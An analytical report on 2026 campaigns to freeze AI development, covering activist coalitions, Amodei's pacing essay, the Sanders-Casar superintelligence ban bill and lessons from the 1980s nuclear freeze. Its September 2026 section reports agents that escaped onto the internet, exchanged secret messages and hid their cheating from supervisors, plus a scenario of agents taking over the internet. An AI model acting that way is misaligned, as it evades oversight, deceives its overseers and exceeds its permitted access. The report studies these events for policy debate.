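Climate Defenders took part in the most visible of these campaigns that autumn, a week of protests in New York from September 19 to 24. *Unplug AI Week of Action* lists a rally at OpenAI's Manhattan office and another at an Amazon building with McKibben among the speakers. Families were to gather outside Google's offices to call for a moratorium on building data centers and on using AI in schools. The organizers wrote that "we can pause this technology" while people work out how to use it well, which is close to what Irreplaceable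 demanded four weeks later. Climate Defenders' own event was on the last day, at a gas-fired power plant in Gowanus, Brooklyn. Organizers blamed demand from data centers for keeping old gas plants open.

Public Citizen works on the same problem through local government. According to Hill Heat, it was due to launch a data center policy toolkit on September 24 with the Climate Justice Alliance and We Build Progress. The event's title, "Communities Take Charge", suggests an audience of residents and local officials.

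The AI risk groups are newer and smaller. Stop the AI Race had organized its own marches. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026, and by the time Warnow took over, it had given presentations in several states and begun forming volunteer teams. It uses what organizers call a snowflake model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders who recruit and lead their own teams. It planned a day of public presentations on AI risk for November 14. Its long-term goal is an international agreement that nobody will build superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

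### The People's AI Action Plan of 2025

Advocacy groups had tried to take a joint position on AI before. Soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan by July 23 of that year. The AI Now Institute and a coalition of other groups responded with a joint statement called the People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute called Trump's order a handout to the technology industry and accused its drafters of setting up "a false choice between safety and innovation". It also objected that the people writing the official plan had close ties to Silicon Valley, venture capital and defense technology firms.

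The groups could already point to one victory. AI companies had lobbied Congress for ten years of protection from state AI laws, and after a public outcry the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. Conservatives fought what was probably the same proposal. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn recalled that a small circle of conservative AI policy specialists came together in a group chat to oppose it and later helped form a separate organization, the Alliance for a Better Future.

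That vote is the best evidence that opponents of the AI industry can win in Washington, but it is weak evidence that they could pass a freeze. The two sides only had to oppose the same thing, and each could do so for its own reasons. To pass a freeze, they would have to agree on a text, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Where the unions stood

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, was the only national union on the partner list. The AFL-CIO, the federation that most large American unions belong to, was not listed. Neither were the Teamsters, the Service Employees International Union, or the two big unions that had backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March: the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

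The teachers and actors had therefore supported the declaration's demands but had not endorsed an immediate stop. Their absence in October doesn't prove that they opposed one. Large unions can take months to approve an endorsement, and this campaign came together in weeks. Some also represent electricians and other construction workers, who get a great deal of work from data centers and could lose it under a stop.

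The unions' absence matters because unions can exert economic pressure that students cannot. Jacobs (2026), in *What the climate movement can learn from organized labor*, argued that climate campaigners need the leverage of a strike that shuts down the economy, and that they can get it only through deep organizing with workers. The same is true for AI campaigners. When students walk out of a lecture, the university loses very little and OpenAI loses nothing. A strike by the electricians who build data centers would cost AI companies money within days, but those workers have the least reason to want one. Most US union contracts also forbid strikes while they are in force, so even a sympathetic union could not simply have joined the October 20 walkout.

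### Existing members and a mostly progressive base

The coalition's main strength was that its partners already had members. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that people worried about AI safety may get what they want only with a broader base. Earlier marches had grown mostly through personal contacts and partner groups. Campus groups offer existing networks of friends, and 19 of the 22 sites that Irreplaceable listed on October 16 were universities or colleges.

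But the members Irreplaceable borrows from its partners have other causes competing for their time. The Sunrise Movement became famous for promoting the Green New Deal, a program of public investment in clean energy and jobs. By March 2026 it barely talked about the idea, as Weigel (2026) observed in *The Green New Deal fades as climate activism evolves*. Its members were concentrating on Democratic candidates' ties to AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. The Sunrise Movement said it wanted a movement able to force Trump out of office, and that this could not be "a single issue movement".

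Sunrise's goal also makes it hard to recruit Republicans, although many on the right distrust AI too. In September, Joe Allen, an ally of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, debated Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and a supporter of Leading the Future. Allen accused AI companies of training replacements for American workers, a complaint that many of the October 20 protesters shared. But he also called a data center an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" (Novak, 2026, *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'*), and Make the Road States and Schools Drop ICE could hardly share a platform with someone who uses such language.

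The Future of Life Institute has had more success in working with both sides, and people from both signed its 2025 statement. In March 2026, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. But getting people who dislike each other to march together is harder than getting them to sign a statement or help with a training course.

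Humans in Control calls itself cross-partisan and plans to question candidates of every party. It is also looking for volunteers in small cities and rural areas, where the other partners' campus networks help little. Irreplaceable wants an endorsement from "every single politician", but it has not shown how it would win over Republicans while raising money through ActBlue.

Aroneanu's group has a clearer answer to the objection that its partners oppose AI for different reasons. Its notice for the September 23 event described the environmental and labor stories of AI as the same story, in which a few Silicon Valley billionaires try to concentrate wealth and power for themselves. This account works well for choosing an opponent but is less help in choosing a law, a decision the plan puts off until 2027. A moratorium on data centers would please Food & Water Watch but do little for a nurse whose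 hospital already uses AI, while a rule on AI in hospitals would do nothing about superintelligence.

The climate groups also know from experience that popular causes can fail. According to figures cited by the Sunrise Movement, 65% of Americans support regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant and 72% support a transition to clean energy, yet Congress has not passed laws to match. Irreplaceable wants to respond by making politicians fear losing their seats. Humans in Control is more cautious. It says grassroots pressure will not be enough without policy experts, diplomats, and technical work on verifying an agreement. It also thinks it is too early to tell whether its volunteers will stay involved and build teams that can run without close direction from staff.

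## September 2026: warnings from inside the AI companies and a bill in Congress

Irreplaceable put seven quotations on its walkout page under the heading "In their own words", all from September 3 to September 14, 2026. In those twelve days, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI progress had to slow down. The quotations show that people close to the technology were frightened, but they are much weaker evidence that those people wanted AI development to stop.

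### The G20 protest and the announcement of the bill

On Wednesday, September 2, hundreds of people protested outside a hotel in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where technology executives were attending an event of the G20, the group of major economies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*, described a crowd angry about AI, data centers and the billionaires behind them. One student complained of polluted air and water. Melisande Timblin, a graduate of the local university, said developers promise hundreds of jobs that last only until construction ends. John Montavon, a former teacher, did not object to the technology but doubted that the people inside the hotel should decide how it develops.

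Inside, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US commerce secretary that AI was "incredible magic of intelligence in a bottle" and that the industry would have to build much more infrastructure to keep it cheap. By then, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both softened their earlier warnings about jobs. Amodei, who once said AI could replace half of white-collar jobs, had begun to call it a multiplier of jobs. So Irreplaceable could quote the executives' latest statements on losing control of AI, but would have needed older ones on unemployment.

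The next day, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the "forthcoming" Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors published the full text on September 23. They based their main argument on the July breach at Hugging Face. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents had gotten onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, one of which read "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating on the test, while admitting to one another that they were breaking their instructions.

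In the release, Sanders and Casar also accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of taking no meaningful steps to back up their own safety promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. The accusation is a little too harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but those pauses were short and the companies decided when to end them.

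Irreplaceable quotes one sentence from this release, in which Sanders calls it "irresponsible for society" to let "them" make their products more advanced. The quotation is accurate and fair. "Them" refers to the leaders of the major AI companies, and Sanders calls for an immediate pause in his next sentence.

### Warnings from researchers, September 8 to 10

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on September 8 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

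On the same day, Evan Hubinger, whose team at Anthropic looks for ways alignment methods could fail, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger then gave a personal estimate of the chance, more than 10% within a decade. The Center for AI Safety reported that month in its newsletter, *AISN #81*, that Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, which Irreplaceable left out. The omission matters less to the case for a freeze, which is aimed at future models, than it would to anyone who took the quotation as a reason to switch off the models already on sale.

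On September 9, Sen. Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, urged people to read someone else's account of AI companies "in a blind race to build a death machine first", and added that the problem "can easily be solved". On September 10, Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who had spent five years at OpenAI, posted that "ai might kill everyone and we need to slow down".

These researchers deserve a hearing because they work with the models and with the methods meant to control them. But Hubinger's 10% is an informed guess, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Another researcher with the same access could reasonably give a much lower or higher figure. Irreplaceable also picked people who were worried, so its selection doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. The worried researchers also disagreed about what to do, since Coxon left Anthropic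 and Hubinger stayed.

### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the July breach. Nobody had been hurt, but Amodei thought that a group of more capable agents that behaved the same way could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of computers, which might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every leading company to act as if the breach had been its own.

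Amodei also explained why he would support a slowdown now when he had seen little sense in one in 2023. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so a six-month pause would have given researchers little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believed that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, which any pause has to face, that people would have no good use for the time.

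His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
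2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The first step makes the others possible because it lets companies check that their rivals comply. It is also the only step Anthropic could take alone, but having evaluators on site does not by itself slow AI development.

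The pacing Amodei proposed is much milder than a freeze. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep building better models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. METR, a nonprofit well suited to that role, later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). On that estimate, Anthropic could halve its pace and still improve its models about as quickly as it did in 2025, when many of the October marchers already thought AI was moving too fast.

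Irreplaceable quotes Amodei's essay word for word: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." It leaves out his next sentence, which begins "Progress will still seem fast". The quotation is fair evidence that the head of a leading company thinks AI is advancing dangerously quickly. But it appears on a page headed "Freeze AI Now!", where a reader could easily think Amodei supports a freeze, and he rules that out three paragraphs later in the essay. He comes close to another of the group's aims when he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

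### Altman and Trump on September 14

Gibson (2026) reported on September 14, in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, that the heads of other large AI companies had joined Amodei's call within days. They included Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models.

In a statement that day, Altman wrote that AI progress could go very badly in two ways, the first being that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Irreplaceable ends the quotation there and omits the second. Altman backed pacing in general terms but published no plan as detailed as Amodei's. His position is consistent with what he had told the commerce secretary twelve days earlier, because a company can improve its models more slowly while building more data centers to serve more customers. Such a slowdown would not help the people who had stood outside the hotel in Chapel Hill.

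Irreplaceable sums up the seven quotations beneath them, writing "The people building AI say it could kill us all." That is true of Hubinger and Gao, and nearly true of Coxon, who had stopped building AI by then. It is not true of the two senators quoted, who do not build AI. The quotations from Amodei and Altman are about speed and control, although both men have warned of extinction elsewhere, most plainly by signing the one-sentence statement of 2023.

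Also on September 14, President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He added that he would call the technology "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If superintelligence is powerful enough to decide a contest between the United States and China, it is hard to see why fears that it might be dangerous are a hoax.

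### "Don't trust the AI bros"

Some critics of the industry distrusted the executives' change of tone. On September 14 the digital rights group Fight for the Future issued a statement titled *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group observed that "doomerism" was going mainstream and that the heads of the leading companies had escalated their rhetoric by calling for a "pause". That word is wrong for Amodei, who had said that training would continue. The error somewhat supports the group's warning, because it shows that an executive who talks about danger can get credit for offering to stop when he has made no such offer.

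*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made a more detailed argument. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure creates a race to the bottom and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But Anthropic was winning that race. It had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public, telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf concluded that people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

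A company in the lead has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down, because a slower race preserves its lead. In his essay, Amodei even presents this as an advantage, promising that coordinated pacing would let developers keep their commercial position. This motive doesn't make the warning false, and Gao and Coxon, who had no company to promote, gave similar warnings. The sensible response is to judge the proposals by what outsiders can check. Embedded evaluators meet that standard fairly well if they can publish their findings, but poorly if the company can choose or dismiss them.

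### Why antitrust law was said to stand in the way

Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in his second step would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If two carmakers secretly agreed to delay their new models by a year, customers would have fewer cars to choose from and would probably pay more. A court would view a joint promise by AI companies to delay their next models in much the same way.

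A good motive may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that Congress had already chosen competition and that an industry could not overrule Congress in the name of safety.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for one. On September 18, before any waiver existed, paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

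The subscribers have a hard case to prove because the law punishes agreements, and competitors who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. Amodei's essay helps the defense, since it describes an agreement as something that still needed the government's help. But even a weak lawsuit gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing training schedules with rivals, and a joint slowdown would require those discussions.

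Antitrust law is a weaker excuse than it sounds, though, because it does not prevent a company from slowing down by itself or admitting evaluators. Nor does it prevent a slowdown ordered by Congress, since companies that obey the same statute have not conspired with each other. The legal difficulty is therefore a reason to prefer legislation, which Sanders and Casar were offering, over promises between companies. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about exempting the companies for *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

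### What the bill would ban and what it would pause

To build support for the bill, Sanders spoke on September 15 at a conference on AI legislation that Steve Bannon also attended, and the next day he brought experts to brief other senators. He and Casar published the full bill on September 23, during a state visit to Washington by China's president, Xi Jinping.

The bill has three main prohibitions. The first is a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence, which the sponsors define as an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

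This is narrower than what the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first proposed. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A good chatbot arguably met that description already. The new wording sets a considerably higher threshold, since a system must beat people rather than match them, and at most tasks rather than a broad range. A court would still have to decide which people to compare the system with, and the choice matters because a model can outperform the average adult at most written tasks long before it outperforms the best specialist in each.

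The second prohibition covers any system with at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, fund, deploy or possess such a system, even if a company used it only internally.

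The third is the pause, which would start at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The 2023 open letter gave no such number. Since the limit applies to systems rather than to individual training runs, it would probably also stop companies from tuning the large models they already have. However, because the limit is fixed, developers will be able to train dangerous models that stay below it as they learn to get more from each operation.

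The pause could not end until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

This lifting condition is much clearer than the freeze campaign's call for "a plan", but it depends heavily on who runs the department. Even if the technology's safety had not changed, a president who opposed the law could end the pause early by approving weak rules, and one who opposed AI could prolong it for years by leaving positions unfilled. Staffing alone might take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its founding law in 2002, but it was assembled from 22 existing agencies, whereas an AI department would have to compete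 for many of its experts with the companies it regulates.

The department would have a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor leading systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

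People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors called the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

The bill has no provision for sharing AI's profits. Sanders had addressed that in a separate bill in June, which proposed a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

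### Would it outlaw existing AI?

In November, Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would criminalize AI systems already in use. Its best evidence was a statement that the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, made when they published the bill. They said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the sponsors' list of forbidden traits.

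The bill's clause covers systems that can "greatly accelerate" research as well as those that can "automate" it. A defender of the bill could argue that no current system automates research, because that would mean doing all of it, and people still direct the work at every leading laboratory. But Amodei wrote in his essay that AI is already greatly accelerating AI research, and that its contribution is the main cause of the recent acceleration. METR likewise attributed most of the extra speed at Anthropic to the use of AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also hidden their cheating from their supervisors, so they probably showed a third trait, the ability to deceive humans.

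Reason is right about the definitions. The strongest models of September 2026 would have been illegal to own on the day the bill became law. Their makers could not easily plead ignorance, because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and recklessness in criminal law generally means ignoring a known risk.

Reason is less convincing when it objects that the bill punishes AI for what it might do rather than for harm it has done. The hacking had already happened, and laws often forbid possessing dangerous things, such as explosives, before anyone gets hurt.

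The more serious problem is that the ban on precursors would keep almost all the models covered by the pause illegal after it ends. Companies with charters are supposed to be able to build advanced AI again at that point, but almost any model large enough to fall under the pause would also be good at programming and could therefore speed up AI research, which would make it a banned precursor. The department could let a company keep a model by supervising the removal of the forbidden trait, but nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to help with AI research while leaving its ability to write other software. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. His claim is true of small and specialized systems but hard to reconcile with the bill's text for the general-purpose models that most people mean by AI.

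Better drafting could fix some of this. For example, Congress could limit the first trait to systems that carry out AI research with little human direction, which is closer to what people fear about recursive self-improvement. By November, Casar himself was talking about a "skinny bill" on that subject alone.

### Support for the bill and its chances

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking in a personal capacity, considered an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). These endorsements support the walkout's demand more strongly than most of the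 quotations Irreplaceable chose, because they back a specific bill that includes a pause.

Other supporters of AI regulation thought the bill went too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had urged the Senate to create an AI agency in 2023 and was open to a temporary pause, even for several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposed a ban that was permanent and bound only the United States. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

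Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to set its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk. His reply answers the case for voluntary promises, but not the worry about China. The bill addresses that worry through diplomacy and export controls, but the pause would begin before either had produced anything new.

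The bill had little chance of passing. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and Trump would have had to sign it. Democrats with presidential ambitions were pursuing regulation rather than a halt. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in mid-September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, released his own plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders published the bill.

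## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s as a model

Irreplaceable's organizers saw the 1980s campaign for a mutual nuclear freeze as a reason to think that marching could work, even with Trump against them and little chance of a law before 2029. On its walkout page, Irreplaceable claims that experts called the freeze idea naive, but that a million people filled Central Park on June 12, 1982, "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

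A crowd of roughly that size did gather, and both governments later cut their arsenals. But they never agreed to a freeze, and their first treaty to eliminate weapons came more than five years after the march. Historians still argue over how much the campaign contributed to the cuts.

The word "freeze" in the slogan "Freeze AI Now" comes from the nuclear freeze campaign. Irreplaceable shows a photograph from a 2022 anniversary march, in which marchers carry a banner reading "Freeze the Arms Race". It also tells students "They walked out in 1982", although June 12 was a Saturday that year and most of the marchers had no school or work to leave.

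### Forsberg's proposal

The campaign grew out of alarm over events in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that many in NATO saw as a potential first-strike weapon, according to a Wilson Center history. In December 1979, NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. *Dr Strangelove Lives On* (Evangelista, 2026) recounts how veterans of the civil rights and Vietnam antiwar movements joined older "Ban the Bomb" campaigners and critics of nuclear power to oppose the arms race.

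Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher and doctoral student at MIT, gave the main peace groups a common demand. They were already asking the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, even if the Soviet Union did not. That December, Forsberg told them to ask both superpowers to stop and predicted that "the great majority of the American people would completely agree", as she recalled in an interview with the historian Wittner quoted in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

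Randall Forsberg published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. Neither country would have to give up weapons it already had. The freeze would preserve the rough balance between them, and deep cuts could follow later.

The same month, European campaigners issued a different appeal, reprinted in the Wilson Center's *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009). They wanted to clear all nuclear weapons from Europe, "from Poland to Portugal", and one of their leading writers, E. P. Thompson, urged each national movement to make unilateral demands of its own government. Opponents could more easily call such demands surrender than Forsberg's plan, which required the Soviet Union to stop too.

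Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa also wrote a strategy for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over the peace groups, then larger organizations, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. Irreplaceable's plan for 2026 to 2030 follows much the same order.

### From western Massachusetts to Central Park

Activists in western Massachusetts, including the former draft resister Randy Kehler, put the freeze on the November 1980 ballot in three state Senate districts, to the dismay of national leaders who feared an early defeat. A yes vote instructed state officials to support a resolution urging the White House to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union. It also called for moving money from nuclear weapons to civilian uses. The measure won 59 percent of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried, according to *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright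 2022), a review of Henry Maar's history of the campaign.

In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a nuclear freeze. That fall, ten states, Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties put the question to their voters, who made up about a third of the US electorate. Voters rejected the freeze only in Arizona and three localities. In 1983 polls, an average of 72 percent favored a freeze and 20 percent opposed it.

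These results are remarkable, but they show broad agreement more than deep commitment. The ballot measures were nonbinding requests to the president. Many voters evidently supported a freeze and still voted for Reagan.

The rally on June 12, 1982, was then the largest political demonstration in American history. Wittner put the crowd at nearly a million, and a photo caption accompanying Cortright's review gives about 750,000. Even the lower figure is 2,500 times the size of the February 2026 march in London. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the US and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

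### What Congress did

In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution. Forsberg had wanted several more years of local organizing before any legislation, but the campaign could hardly refuse the senators' help. Members of Congress then amended the text until it was muddled and contradictory. The House passed it in May 1983, but the Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar resolution. Neither would have bound the president.

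The 1984 election went worse. Every major Democratic presidential candidate endorsed the freeze, but the nominee, Walter Mondale, lost to Reagan in a landslide. Maar thinks the defeat did the freeze campaign "irreparable damage". Cortright, who led the peace group SANE in those years, considers that an overstatement because membership in SANE and other groups kept growing.

The movement had more success when it opposed weapons funding. In December 1982, Congress withheld the money Reagan wanted to start producing the MX, a large new missile with ten warheads, but did not end the program. According to *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983), no modern president had lost a vote on a major weapons appropriation before. A separate campaign against the MX kept lobbying, and the planned number of missiles eventually fell from 200 to 50.

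The government also abandoned a plan to move the missiles around a network of roads in Utah and Nevada, which by one estimate would have involved more than 20,000 square miles. Congress later cut off money for nuclear tests after another long lobbying effort.

### Did Washington and Moscow step back?

They did not do so quickly. In November 1983, seventeen months after the Central Park rally, the first of NATO's new missiles arrived in Europe, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on limiting them. By October 1986, when Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland, the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear weapons, according to Beyond Nuclear International's *A missed chance for real peace* (2026).

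The big agreements came afterward. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles, including the SS-20s and the new American ones. The START I treaty of 1991 cut long-range weapons. These agreements went further than a freeze by destroying existing weapons, but they let both countries keep building other kinds.

Wittner credits the campaign with achieving its objectives because, he says, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. This is too generous, since the US Navy was still putting new Trident II missiles on submarines, and the Soviet Union no longer existed by the end of 1991.

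### Who changed Reagan's policy?

Records of the Reagan administration show that it worked against the freeze campaign, although a former freeze activist wrote in CounterPunch that Reagan "completely ignored the Freeze as if it didn't exist". David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled a widespread view that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defense program. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who were to travel the country speaking against it. Reagan told reporters that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign and cited two *Reader's Digest* articles, but the FBI found no evidence of Soviet control.

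Reagan changed how he talked about nuclear war early in the campaign. On April 17, 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, he said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He kept repeating the line, and in November 1985 he and Gorbachev issued it as a joint statement. This was a shift, because members of his administration had previously talked about surviving such a war. Pressure from the freeze campaign is the most likely reason for its timing. The Central Park rally took place eight weeks after the radio address, so it cannot have prompted the change.

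America's allies have a better claim than the freeze campaign to have persuaded Reagan to negotiate. Secretary of State Alexander Haig recalled, in a passage quoted by History News Network, that he wanted talks fairly soon, partly because support for unilateral disarmament was growing in West Germany and other European countries. In May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, Reagan committed to negotiating as well as deploying missiles. That November, he proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles, which is essentially what the INF Treaty did six years later. The American freeze campaign was still small then. Protesters deserve some credit for the offer, but mainly those in Europe, whose demands were more radical than Forsberg's.

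Some scholars attribute Reagan's turn toward conciliation to his own views. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that he made this turn by January 1984, over a year before Gorbachev took power, largely because he had become afraid of an accidental war. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) traces his dislike of the weapons back much further. The freeze campaign could still have influenced him under either account. Arms control remained a political issue partly because of the campaign, and in the fall of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

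Gorbachev's leadership best explains the timing of Reagan's arms agreements with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, halted Soviet nuclear tests that summer without waiting for the United States, and accepted deep cuts that his predecessors had refused. Wittner argues that the movement also deserves credit, since Gorbachev met its leaders often and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations. But he also faced a weak economy and had good reason to flatter the Western public, so his statement is only moderate evidence of the movement's influence. When Wittner presented his thesis at the Wilson Center, a former State Department historian and a retired arms control negotiator broadly agreed with it but disputed important parts.

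Conservatives credit Reagan's military buildup, rather than the freeze campaign, with ending the Cold War. George Bush said that the Soviet Union collapsed because it could not keep up with the buildup, and that listening to the "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War, according to an essay on ZNetwork. The INF Treaty is the best evidence for part of this view. If both sides had frozen in 1982, the Soviet Union would have kept its SS-20s, and NATO would have had no new missiles to trade for them. But NATO's deployment at first led only to a Soviet walkout from the talks, and the two sides reached no deal until the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted one.

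The freeze campaign probably softened Reagan's language, left him with fewer missiles than he wanted and made it politically harder for him to avoid talks. This was a considerable achievement for a movement that lost in the Senate, but the treaties also depended on Gorbachev, whose rise to power was not the result of American protests.

### Lovely's case for copying it

In his September 2026 article in The Nation, Lovely argues that people who want to stop AI companies from replacing human workers don't need to invent a new kind of movement. He admires the freeze campaign for choosing a demand that anyone could understand, which opened up a debate that people with technical degrees had dominated. The campaign also reached well beyond the left, partly because Reagan's belligerence pushed retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labor unions and balanced-budget hawks into the same coalition.

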